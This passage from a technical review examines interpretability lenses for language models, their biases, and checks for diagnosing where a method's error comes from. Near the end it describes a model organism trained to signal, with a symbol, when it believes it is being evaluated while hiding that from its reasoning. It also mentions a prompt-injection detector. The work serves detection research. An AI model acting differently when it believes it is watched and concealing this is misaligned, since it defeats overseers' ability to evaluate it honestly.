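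A lens that relied on its offset would give much the same result, because it would return common tokens whatever the input. The paper rejects this possibility based on two checks. The first found that the lens and the final layer gave frequent tokens similar probabilities. But the offset in the three-token example also passes this check, because it gives "the" an average probability of 0.50, the same as the model, even though it ranks "the" first on every prompt.

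In the second check, the researchers reduced updates for the most frequent token a thousandfold when training the lenses, and that token still dominated the early layers. This is better evidence against a simple training artefact. It may not rule one out, since the model also assigns the token some probability at other positions, which an offset could learn.

The paper's conclusion that early layers contain little information about the next word may well be right. It is much less clear whether the model itself makes a guess in those layers, because the logit lens returns mostly rare tokens from them. The finding that words such as "the" reach the top rank around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20, has a similar weakness, because an offset in the lens would put common words near the top from the start. Gurnee and colleagues studied a different model, so the best check would be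 to remove the offset from the Pythia lenses and repeat the analysis.

The paper's evidence on multiple-choice questions is stronger. The tuned lens showed the valid options (such as A, B, C and D) rising to the top ranks by the middle layers, with the choice between them coming later. The researchers then replaced hidden states with ones from a sentiment task. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but after a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". This experiment didn't use the lens, yet that depth closely matched the transition the lens had shown.

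### When the output is the target

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) uses tuned lenses on protein models to measure how close each layer's implied prediction is to the final one. A lens should skip to the output for this purpose, since intermediate concepts don't matter, but part of any early improvement may still come from the offset.

Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to estimate how hard a question is for a model. They counted the layers before the top answer stopped changing and compared this depth with how late in training the model's answer had settled. The two measures were positively correlated on all 11 tasks in their table, and the correlation was higher than with the logit lens on eight of them.

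The tuned lens paper also tests a way to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a prompt to make the model misbehave. A detector fitted only to normal sequences of tuned-lens predictions scored an AUROC of almost 1 on five of nine tasks. A simpler method, which measured how unusual the middle layer's hidden state was, did equally well on those five and better on two others, so the lens wasn't essential for detection.

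The choice of lens may matter less when researchers compare two readings from the same layer. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when an open model can explain the behaviour of a closed one. They deleted one sentence at a time from prompts and recorded how much each deletion changed the model's preference for "true" over "false". They used the logit lens to compare these effects across five open models. The squared correlation between models was at most about 0.08 in the first half of their layers and 0.40 at the output.

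The logit lens could have caused the low early agreement, so they repeated the analysis with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts. They found no sign that the choice of lens had a significant effect. The check used one random seed and only a few layers, so it could have missed a modest difference. The offset finding would also predict this result for early layers, because subtracting the reading without a sentence from the reading with it cancels the offset, apart from its effect on the normalisation.

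Tuned-lens readings can also carry information that their top tokens don't show. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object, then trained probes to recover other facts about the image from different parts of the model's computation. One set of probes used only the tuned lens's logits for "yes" and "no" at every layer, 66 to 82 numbers depending on the model. The table gives linear-probe results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

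| Input to the probe | Object's colour (accuracy) | Object's size (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens logits for "yes" and "no", all layers | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Equally many of the highest final logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

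The tuned-lens logits retained much of the information about the object, including properties that the question didn't mention. The comparison with the final "yes" and "no" logits is uneven, because the probe on those logits had only two numbers as input. A probe given as many final logits as tuned-lens logits did as well as the tuned-lens probe on size and better on colour, but slightly worse on the number of other objects. When Fedzechkina and colleagues used the tuned-lens logits from one intermediate layer at a time, they almost always got worse results than with the final logits.

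## The Jacobian lens

Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens uses one fixed matrix per layer, followed by the model's own unembedding. Researchers compute this matrix by differentiating the model at many points in ordinary text and averaging the results, rather than by training it to predict anything. The matrix describes how a small change in a hidden state typically affects the final layer.

### Building the lens

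*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the method in July 2026. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and let $h_{L,t'}$ be the final hidden state at the same position or a later one. The Jacobian between them is

$$K_{t,t'}=\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the final state changes as the $j$-th number of the earlier state changes. Because the later layers are nonlinear, $K$ differs from one text to the next. The procedure has four steps:

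1. Run a sequence of 128 tokens of ordinary text through the model.
2. Compute $K_{t,t'}$ for every pair of positions with $t'\geq t$. One sequence has up to 8,256 such pairs.
3. Average over all the pairs and over 1,000 sequences. The result is the lens matrix, $J_\ell$.
4. To read a new hidden state, multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the usual normalisation and unembedding, $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$.

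The second step takes less computation than it might seem, because a single pass of backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, gives one row of the matrix for every layer and all pairs of positions. A model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers therefore needs 4,096 passes per sequence. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues differentiated the state one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings.

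In the two-token example from the discussion of the logit lens, the hidden state (2, 1) decodes as "yes", but the model outputs "no". If the later layers swap the two coordinates, the Jacobian is that swap, and the lens correctly returns "no". If they instead add (0, 3) to every state, the derivative of this constant is zero, so the Jacobian is the identity and the lens still returns "yes". The Jacobian lens therefore corrects for changes of coordinates but not for the average update, which the tuned lens captures with its offset.

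Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) used a similar method three years earlier in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They approximated one relation at a time, such as the relation that maps a musician (Miles Davis) to their instrument (the trumpet), by averaging both the Jacobian and an offset over several examples. This estimate is unbiased if everything else that affects the output has an average value and an average derivative of zero.

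*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* reports that the averaged matrix worked better when multiplied by a constant greater than 1, and a re-creation of the paper found the same. The average derivative was therefore too small to reproduce the full change from subject to object. The Jacobian lens doesn't need this correction, because it has no offset and the normalisation cancels any constant that multiplies the whole matrix. But normalisation can't correct a matrix that understates some directions more than others.

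### How many prompts it needs

Gurnee and colleagues fitted the lens on between 1 and 1,000 sequences. With 10, it already did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens, and it improved modestly with more data. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic had requested, Neel Nanda (2026) describes 10 sequences as almost as good as 1,000 and a single one as respectable.

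Ten sequences contain 1,280 tokens, while the tuned-lens recipe from 2023 used 65.5 million. One reason for the difference is that a regression gets only one input vector and one output vector from each position. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, least squares needs at least 4,096 positions to determine a unique matrix. Differentiation gives an entire matrix at every position. Averaging these matrices also avoids estimating how the inputs are correlated, which is also why a difference of means is more stable than a logistic regression.

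If the sequences are independent, going from 10 to 1,000 cuts the typical sampling error in each entry by a factor of 10. The small improvement in the readings suggests that most of the remaining error has another cause. Sampling may account for more of the error in early layers. On GPT-2 medium, the sampling error at layer 4 was about four times that at layer 20, so matching layer 20's precision at layer 4 would take about 16 times as many sequences.

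### Heavy tails and the choice of average

Some Jacobians are far larger than the rest, so a few prompts or positions can dominate the mean. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried leaving out the first several positions of each sequence, positions with unusually large hidden states, and prompts with unusually large Jacobians. They also compared each matrix entry's mean across prompts with its median.

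The median is less sensitive to outliers than the mean, but it estimates a different quantity. Suppose an entry is 0.1 on nine prompts and 5.1 on the tenth. The mean is 0.6 and the median is 0.1. The median is the better choice if the tenth value is an artefact, but if that value reflects a real effect that occurs in one text out of ten, the median discards the effect even when more prompts are added.

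The choice made little difference on Sonnet 4.5. The mean was slightly better for recovering intermediate concepts. Holding the attention patterns fixed during differentiation sometimes produced directions with a larger effect on the output.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, took the opposite approach and kept only the largest Jacobians. They define the energy of a pair of positions as the squared size of its Jacobian. In Qwen3-8B, a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the energy. In many of these pairs, the two positions were the same or close together. Others involved a few special positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

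They then fitted several lenses on the same 200 texts, each with a different selection of pairs, and tested them on six tasks like those Gurnee and colleagues used. The table gives averages over the tasks. The "concept" column shows the number of layer and position combinations where a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. The "next token" column shows the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, where the actual next token ranked first.

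| Pairs in the average | Concept | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Top 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Top 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| Different positions only | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Keeping the top 20% raised the concept count by 18%. About 40% of that gain came from multilingual prompts, where the count rose from 40.1 to 48.4. On two-step factual questions, it fell from 16.6 to 16.4. Yan and colleagues tested one model, reported no error bars, and compared the cutoffs on the same prompts they used to measure the gain. The count also doesn't penalise a lens for showing irrelevant concepts.

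Yan and colleagues describe the discarded pairs as noise, but the filter also changes the quantity being estimated from the average effect over all pairs to the average over the most influential ones. Fitting both lenses on several thousand texts would help separate these explanations, because the filter's advantage should mostly disappear if it only removes sampling noise.

### When the average derivative equals the regression slope

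Yan and colleagues also asked how the average Jacobian relates to $W^*$, the best least-squares map. The answer comes from a result known as Stein's identity. Take a single number $h$ with density $p$ and a smooth function $f$. If $f(h)p(h)$ goes to zero at both extremes, integration by parts gives

$$E[f'(h)]=\int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh=-\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh.$$

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the derivative of the density is $p'(h)=-\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(h)$. Substituting this gives

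$$E[f'(h)]=\frac{E[f(h)(h-\mu)]}{\sigma^2}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)},$$

and the right-hand side is the least-squares slope. The same argument for vectors gives

$$E[J_f(h)]=\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}=W^*.$$

So for normally distributed inputs, averaging derivatives and fitting a regression lead to the same matrix, however curved the function is.

For other distributions they can differ a lot. Let $f(h)=h^3$, and compare a standard normal variable with a Laplace variable, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. The derivative is $3h^2$, so its average is 3 in both cases. The regression slope is $E[h^4]$, which is 3 for the normal variable and 6 for the Laplace variable. A line with slope $c$ has a squared error of

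$$E[(h^3-ch)^2]=E[h^6]-2c\,E[h^4]+c^2,$$

where $E[h^6]$ is 15 for the normal variable and 90 for the Laplace variable.

| Distribution | Average derivative | Regression slope | Error with average derivative | Error with regression slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Laplace | 3 | 6 | 63 | 54 |

The slopes differ because a regression is also a weighted average of derivatives, with weights that depend on the distribution. For the normal variable, every observation counts equally. For this Laplace variable, the weight is $(1+\sqrt2\,|h|)/2$, so extreme values, where the cubic is steepest, count for more. (The median derivative would be only about 0.72.)

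### The exact error as an estimate of the output

The difference between 63 and 54 follows from a general formula. Subtract the averages from $f(h)$ and $h$, and write the results as $\tilde f$ and $\tilde h$. For any matrix $J$,

$$\tilde f-J\tilde h=(\tilde f-W^*\tilde h)+(W^*-J)\tilde h.$$

The first bracket is the residual of the best linear map, which is uncorrelated with the second term, so the squared errors add up:

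$$E|\tilde f-J\tilde h|^2=\underbrace{E|\tilde f-W^*\tilde h|^2}_{\text{curvature}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{tr}\big[(W^*-J)\,\Sigma\,(W^*-J)^\top\big]}_{\text{slope gap}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the Laplace example, the curvature term is 54 and the slope gap adds $(6-3)^2\times1=9$.

Yan and colleagues' formula for the total error adds the squared slope gap without weighting it by $\Sigma$. This is correct only if every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. If the Laplace variable had a variance of 4, the slopes would be 12 and 24. The gap would then add $12^2\times4=576$ to the error, while the unweighted formula gives 144. In a real model, some directions vary far more than others, so the same slope gap can add a large error in one direction and a negligible one in another.

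The Jacobian lens also has no offset, so its error includes another term, $|E[f(h)]-J\,E[h]|^2$, whenever its average prediction differs from the average of $f(h)$. For example, if $h$ is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, both slopes for $h^3$ are 6 and the curvature error is 24. The average of $h^3$ is 4, but the lens's average prediction is 6, which adds 4 to the error.

On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the curvature error and the slope gap were both smaller in layers closer to the output. They suggest that the lens fails in early layers because both are large there. They also report that the measured total error supports their theory, but because of the missing weights, this is better evidence for the trend across layers than for the formula.

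Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer hidden states are far from normally distributed. A few coordinates take values orders of magnitude larger than the others. But Yan and colleagues give an exact expression for the gap when the inputs aren't normal, so the objection applies to treating the lens as approximately a regression, not to their general identity.

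Even normal inputs wouldn't make the average derivative equal to the regression slope in a transformer, because a final state also depends on other positions. Suppose the output is $y=h+c$, where $c$ comes from another token, and $h$ and $c$ are both standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. If $c$ is held fixed, $y$ changes by the same amount as $h$, so the average derivative is 1. The regression slope is 1.8, because $c$ is on average 0.8 higher when $h$ is 1 higher.

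### Why a slope gap need not be an error

The regression slope is the right quantity for predicting the output from the hidden state. The Jacobian lens instead estimates how the output would change if the hidden state were altered slightly. In the two-token example, that effect is 1, and a slope of 1.8 would overstate it. Similarly, adding 0.01 to every value of the Laplace variable raises the average of $h^3$ by about 0.03, as the average derivative predicts, while the regression slope predicts 0.06.

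The average Jacobian has no approximation error for this target, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains. Let $u_v$ be token $v$'s row of the unembedding, including the linear part of the final normalisation. A small change $\delta$ in the hidden state changes the token's score by $u_v^\top K\delta$, and averaging this over many contexts gives $u_v^\top J_\ell\,\delta$. The vector $J_\ell^\top u_v$ is therefore the direction in which a small step raises the token's score fastest on average.

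This also helps explain why the Jacobian lens shows intermediate steps better than the tuned lens does. Nanda points out that a regression picks up everything that tends to accompany a concept, including results that later layers will compute from it. A very small change doesn't set off most of this computation, because it is too small to switch neurons on or off. Averaging over texts also helps, because strengthening "Mars" may raise the score of "red" when the prompt asks about the planet's colour, but in most other texts about Mars it mainly makes the model more likely to write "Mars". If later layers turned "Mars" into "red" in every text, the Jacobian lens would return "red" as well.

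The argument covers only small changes to the hidden state, but the lens applies the matrix to the whole state. For the Laplace variable, the lens turns a value of 3 into 9, while the true output is 27. A high score for "spider" therefore means that the hidden state points in a direction that usually promotes the word. The score doesn't measure how much the model's answer to this prompt depends on that direction.

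#### What survives the averaging

Ostrow and colleagues interpret the lens differently. They note that an average Jacobian need not resemble any individual one. For example, if the Jacobian passes on only the first coordinate of a hidden state in half of all contexts and only the second in the other half, the average passes on half of each coordinate, which no individual Jacobian does. They computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models, and in a two-dimensional projection the average was visibly separate from the individual matrices.

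They then ask which directions keep a large effect after averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they show that

$$|J_\ell v|=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect. The factors $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the effects agree across later token positions and across contexts, respectively. If a direction has the same effect of size 1 everywhere, the average effect also has size 1. If a direction has an effect of size 3 that raises a token's score in half of the contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average effect is zero.

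This equation follows from the definitions, so it would hold in any model. Ostrow and colleagues tested whether the directions that the lens finds are also consistent on new text. They fitted lenses on 512 Wikipedia articles and took the 50 directions that each lens matrix amplified most. On held-out news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes, the three factors declined steadily from the first direction to the last, and the lens directions were consistently more coherent than random ones. The directions of greatest variance in the hidden states often had large effects but showed no such clear order.

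They also trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which they controlled how long, how steadily and how consistently each hidden variable affected later tokens. The lens generally ranked the variables in the order the theory predicted. The evidence from language models is more limited, because it covers one layer per model, one fitting dataset and one range of distances between tokens. It also concerns the directions the matrix amplifies most, while a reading uses one direction per vocabulary token.

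If the theory is right, the lens picks up stable information, such as the topic of a passage, more readily than information that changes with every word. It can also miss a concept that has opposite effects in different contexts. This is a systematic error for anyone who wants a complete list of the model's intermediate concepts, and using more text wouldn't fix it.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) keeps more of the variation between contexts by dividing each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobians within each cluster. It then combines the eight matrices with separate weights, some of which can be negative. If the clusters are equally large, each average uses an eighth of the data, so its variance is about eight times as high. The combined matrix is the average effect over ordinary text only if the weights match the cluster sizes.

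### Comparison with the other lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on reading intermediate concepts, on changing the model's answer and on predicting its output.

| Test | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering known intermediate concepts | Second | Last | Best on all six prompt sets |
| Effect on the output of removing the concept's direction (two-step questions) | About half the Jacobian lens's | About half the Jacobian lens's | Largest |
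| Changing the answer by swapping two concepts | Less often | Less often | Most often, on all three model sizes |
| Predicting the model's next token | Usually second | Best | Usually last |

The Jacobian lens did somewhat better than the logit lens on two-step questions and word associations, and by a larger margin on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on word associations and poetry, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

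The recovery score counts a concept as found if it reaches the top ranks at any layer, so it doesn't measure how often a lens displays concepts that the model isn't using. Nanda adds that much of the measured advantage comes from including later token positions, since versions of the Jacobian lens limited to the current token only slightly outperformed the logit lens. However, Gurnee and colleagues told Nanda that even these versions seemed better in practice at earlier layers. The score may not reflect this, because the concept often remains visible in later layers, where the logit lens works well.

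The method chooses directions for their effect on the output, which partly guarantees a good result on the removal test. The swaps are stronger evidence, because answering "6" after a swap from "spider" to "ant" requires the later layers to use the new concept, not just repeat it.

### Replications

Nanda and two students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted it on 25 sequences of 128 tokens and wrote new test prompts suited to this weaker model. The readings and swaps worked on multilingual prompts, and they also reproduced the result for misspelled words. Scores on word associations were low, but Nanda counts that test as a success because it accepted only one answer and related words ranked highly.

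The results for poetry and arithmetic did not replicate. Nanda suggests that mistakes in the experiment or the model's lower ability might explain this. Using too few sequences could also have contributed, although 10 were nearly enough on Sonnet 4.5.

On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answer, but swapping the final answer directly worked better. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, swapping "France" could change the answer without the model taking two steps. In Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept was significantly more effective than swapping the final answer, which counts against this explanation there. Nanda thinks the Qwen questions may have been too easy.

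*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on four open models. Ni and Zou fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data. They asked questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. Simulated peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer. When the model repeated that answer, Ni and Zou checked whether the original intermediate concept, here Spain, was still among the lens's top 100 tokens.

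Ni and Zou subtracted the rate for an unrelated control concept. With the Jacobian lens, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 0.06, 0.00 and 0.05 with the logit lens. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was only 0.03 even with the Jacobian lens. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, they had selected layers where the Jacobian lens did better on separate development questions, so the comparison on Gemma is fairer. When Gemma's original answer did not change, the two lenses were close, at 0.61 and 0.54.

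The advantage also depended on the cutoff of 100 tokens. When Ni and Zou compared full rankings, the logit lens placed the original concept above the control about as clearly as the Jacobian lens on Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly more clearly on Gemma. The Jacobian lens mainly helped by ranking the concept high enough for a researcher to notice it.

An independent replication on GPT-2 failed. At all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did. This alone doesn't contradict the results on Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens was also the worst at predicting the output. But on GPT-2 it also did worse than the logit lens at predicting the tokens one to five positions further on, which is closer to its intended use.

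Increasing the fitting set from 30 to 150 sequences left the GPT-2 results almost unchanged. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the typical rank in early layers about twentyfold, which suggests that unusual early positions had distorted the average, but the logit lens still performed better. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The replication didn't test whether the Jacobian lens could recover known intermediate concepts, so it doesn't show whether the main advantage seen on Sonnet 4.5 exists in GPT-2.

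### Early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens's readings are mostly noise. Its token directions there are nearly orthogonal to those of the other two lenses. They also lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, so the readings depend on only a small part of the hidden state.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model needs several layers of processing before it forms concepts that it could put into words. Under the theories of Yan and Ostrow and their colleagues, the lens may be at fault instead. When more layers remain, the function from hidden state to output is more curved, and the effect of changing the hidden state may depend more on the context and so cancel out in the average. Sampling error could also contribute. The test with 1 to 1,000 sequences can't rule this out, because a concept counted as recovered if it appeared at any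 layer.

A modified version of the Jacobian lens provides some evidence that early layers contain readable concepts. It treats the divisor in each normalisation, and part of each neuron's nonlinear response, as constants during backpropagation. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the modified lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, at the word "sushi", while the ordinary lens first showed it at layer 14. In most of the larger models tested, removing the modified lens's directions from the first half of the layers also reduced accuracy on two-step questions more than removing the ordinary lens's directions did.

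The noise in those models therefore can't be due only to a lack of concepts. But the modified matrix is no longer an average of true derivatives, so its success doesn't show whether curvature, inconsistent effects or sampling error degrades the original. The comparison also used only open models, so it doesn't show what the early layers of Sonnet 4.5 contain.

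## How to find which error limits a method

A poor reading can be hard to explain. The Jacobian lens, for example, gives noisy readings in early layers, and sampling error, curvature and the model itself are all plausible causes. Seven checks can usually narrow down the cause: fixing the target, refitting on separate samples, varying the sample size, enlarging the map, changing the data, testing on a known answer, and intervening. The order matters because the later checks are easy to misread without the earlier ones.

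### Fix the target

Before fitting anything, a researcher should write down the correct reading for a few prompts. For the Mars prompt, the correct reading is "red" if the target is the model's next output and "Mars" if the target is the intermediate step. Barez and colleagues likewise distinguish the logit lens and tuned lens, which mainly estimate the next token, from the Jacobian lens.

If a researcher chooses the wrong target, more data won't correct it, and most of the other checks won't reveal it because they compare readings with that same target.

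### Fit the map twice

The next check is to split the training data into two separate halves, fit the map to each, and apply both maps to the same new examples. Call the two predictions $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$. For any three numbers,

$$\tfrac12\big[(y-\hat y_1)^2+(y-\hat y_2)^2\big]=\tfrac12(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2+(y-\hat y_1)(y-\hat y_2).$$

Averaged over the new examples, the left side is the mean squared error of the two maps. The first term on the right estimates the variance, and the second estimates the squared bias plus the noise.

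To see why, let $\bar y(h)$ be the average prediction over all possible training samples, and let $f(h)$ again be the average target at $h$. Each miss has three parts:

$$y-\hat y_k=\underbrace{y-f(h)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{f(h)-\bar y(h)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\bar y(h)-\hat y_k}_{\text{scatter}}.$$

The noise and the bias are the same for both maps, so subtracting one miss from the other leaves only the difference between two independent scatter terms. The expected square of that difference is twice the variance. Multiplying the two misses gives, on average, the squared noise plus the squared bias. The other products average to zero because the scatter terms have mean zero and are independent of each other and of the new example.

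In the 100-coordinate example with 1,000 examples per fit, the variance is a little over 0.05 and the mean product of the errors is 0.5, so even unlimited data could remove only about a tenth of the error. One pair of fits is enough to show this, because the variance estimate would typically be off by about 0.01 and the mean product, with 10,000 test examples, by about 0.02. With only 200 examples per fit, the two terms would be about equal, and more data would be well worth having.

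Variance can look like bias if both halves contain prompts from the same templates, because the two maps then share the errors those templates cause, and the shared errors end up in the product. The split should therefore put all prompts from a template in the same half. A strong ridge penalty adds bias unrelated to nonlinearity. The variance estimate is for a map fitted to half the data, so a map fitted to all of it would have roughly half that variance.

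The formula also works for the predicted probabilities of a yes-or-no probe, with labels of 0 and 1. It has no counterpart for AUROC.

#### Lenses have no label noise

A lens trained to predict the final hidden state doesn't need human labels, which contain mistakes. The researcher can get the exact target for any number of texts by running the rest of the model, so the mean product of the errors contains no label noise.

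However, the final state also depends on other token positions. In the earlier example, the output is $y=h+c$, where $c$ comes from another token and has a correlation of 0.8 with $h$. The best map, $1.8h$, leaves an error of $c-0.8h$, which has variance $1-0.8^2=0.36$. No function of $h$ can reduce this variance, even though the model is linear and deterministic. Two lenses fitted to separate texts would agree closely, and the mean product of their errors would be about 0.36, which could easily be mistaken for nonlinearity. A map that also takes $c$ as input would have no error, so letting the map read other positions is a good way to test whether they are the source of the error.

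### Vary the sample size, then the map

If the two fits disagree, more examples should help. Variance usually falls as $1/n$, so doubling the sample in the 100-coordinate example should lower the total error from about 0.56 to 0.53. If the mean product also falls, part of the bias came from the finite sample, for instance through a penalty. If the error stops falling, one of the other causes is probably limiting it, although the error can also level off temporarily. Testing a wide range of sample sizes, such as the 32 to a million labels that Wu and Wei used, makes it less likely that a temporary plateau is mistaken for a lasting one. For the Jacobian lens, 10 sequences worked almost as well as 1,000, so sampling probably wasn't the main limit on its overall score.

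Next, the researcher keeps the data fixed and tries a larger family of maps, such as an MLP. The usual comparison of total errors is unreliable because the MLP has more variance, so the researcher fits each kind of map twice and compares the mean products of the two fits' errors. These products exclude the variance and contain the same noise, so their difference estimates how much squared bias the larger map removes. The two MLPs should start from different random weights so that the differences between them include this source of variation.

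A lower mean product suggests approximation error in the linear map. Control labels then help show whether the MLP could have produced the gain by memorising words. If the mean product doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. In the 100-coordinate example, adding all 5,050 squares and pairwise products would include the one missing input, but 1,000 examples would be far too few to fit them without a penalty. A strong penalty would add its own bias.

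### Change the data

Two probes trained on separate halves of a dataset can agree closely and still fail on other text, because both halves came from the same source. A researcher can test for this by training one probe on the original kind of text and another on the new kind, then evaluating both on the new kind. If only the second does well, a linear map can recover the label from the new text, but the first probe learned the wrong map.

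Comparing directions from different datasets can also reveal the problem. Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that concept vectors for the same concept could have low cosine similarity when they came from different image collections. Resampling within one collection would not have revealed this. But directions can also differ along dimensions in which the hidden states barely vary, so scores on new text are more reliable.

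### Test on a known answer

Some targets have no reliable labels, such as whether a model has noticed that it is being tested. Asking the model changes the prompt, and the model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, avoided this problem by training an answer into a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing fictional models that write the symbol § in their replies whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Then they trained it to stop mentioning evaluations or the symbol in its written reasoning.

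The symbol's frequency depended on what the prompt said about evaluation. On a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5% of replies normally and in 94% when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. When the prompt stated that it wasn't, the rate fell below 1% on all 14 datasets tested. But on tasks where the model used tools, the rate stayed below 7% even when the prompt announced an evaluation, so the symbol is a poor label for those tasks.

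Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states that came before it. They tested ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring words in the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state. They built all of these on the original model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each, using the hidden state from just before the model began its reasoning.

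| Test set | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the best versions were chosen on the same test sets. The BBH results are also suspect, because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97.

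The poor results don't show which error was responsible. The probes were trained on the original model, using prompts that stated the setting or reasoning that mentioned a test, so both their training data and their target differed from what they were scored on. A probe trained directly on the symbol would help explain the failure. If it did well, a linear map can recover the information. If it did badly despite plenty of data, the model may not yet have computed the symbol at that point, or the information may be nonlinear. Donnelly and colleagues avoided such a probe because they wanted to test methods that aren't given the answer in advance.

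Planting an answer through training may create a representation that ordinary models don't have, so success on a planted answer is weaker evidence than success on a natural case.

### Intervene on the direction

The last check is whether changing the hidden state along the direction changes the model's behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures how much of each of two lens directions the hidden state contains, then swaps the two amounts and leaves everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. If the answer changes as predicted, and changes of the same size along random directions have little effect, the model probably uses the direction. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

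An effective intervention doesn't prove that a probe's direction gives accurate readings. One of Donnelly and colleagues' ten probes was the difference between the average hidden states on prompts about evaluation and prompts about ordinary use. On WildChat, pushing the hidden states towards evaluation along this direction raised the rate of the symbol from 15% to 38%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 1%. But the direction predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance.

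Both results can be true. Suppose texts with and without the symbol differ by 1 unit along a direction, while unrelated features vary along it with a standard deviation of 10. The AUROC would be about 0.53, but pushing every text's hidden state 10 units along that direction could still have a large effect. In the experiment, each push was about a tenth of the hidden state's length and was repeated at six layers.

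The table summarises the most common results.

| Symptom | Likely limit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two fits disagree, and the error falls as examples are added | Estimation error | More independent examples, a tuned penalty or fewer inputs |
| Two fits agree, and a larger map has less bias on real labels without doing well on control labels | Approximation error | Product terms, a second linear output or a different layer |
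| Two fits agree, and a larger map doesn't help | Noise, wrong labels or missing information | Better labels, other layers or more token positions |
| Low error on the training source, high error elsewhere | Different data | Training text that resembles the text in use |
| Accurate next-token predictions, but known intermediate concepts don't appear | Wrong target | A method built for that target |
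| Accurate readings, but interventions have no effect | The model may not use the direction | No causal claim without further interventions |
| Strong interventions, but poor readings | Other features vary along the direction | A probe trained to predict the label |

### Sparse autoencoder probes

The same checks work for other interpretability methods. For example, a probe can read only a few of the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a hidden state. This probe has very few weights to estimate, so it should do well when labels are scarce if one of the extracted features matches the label.

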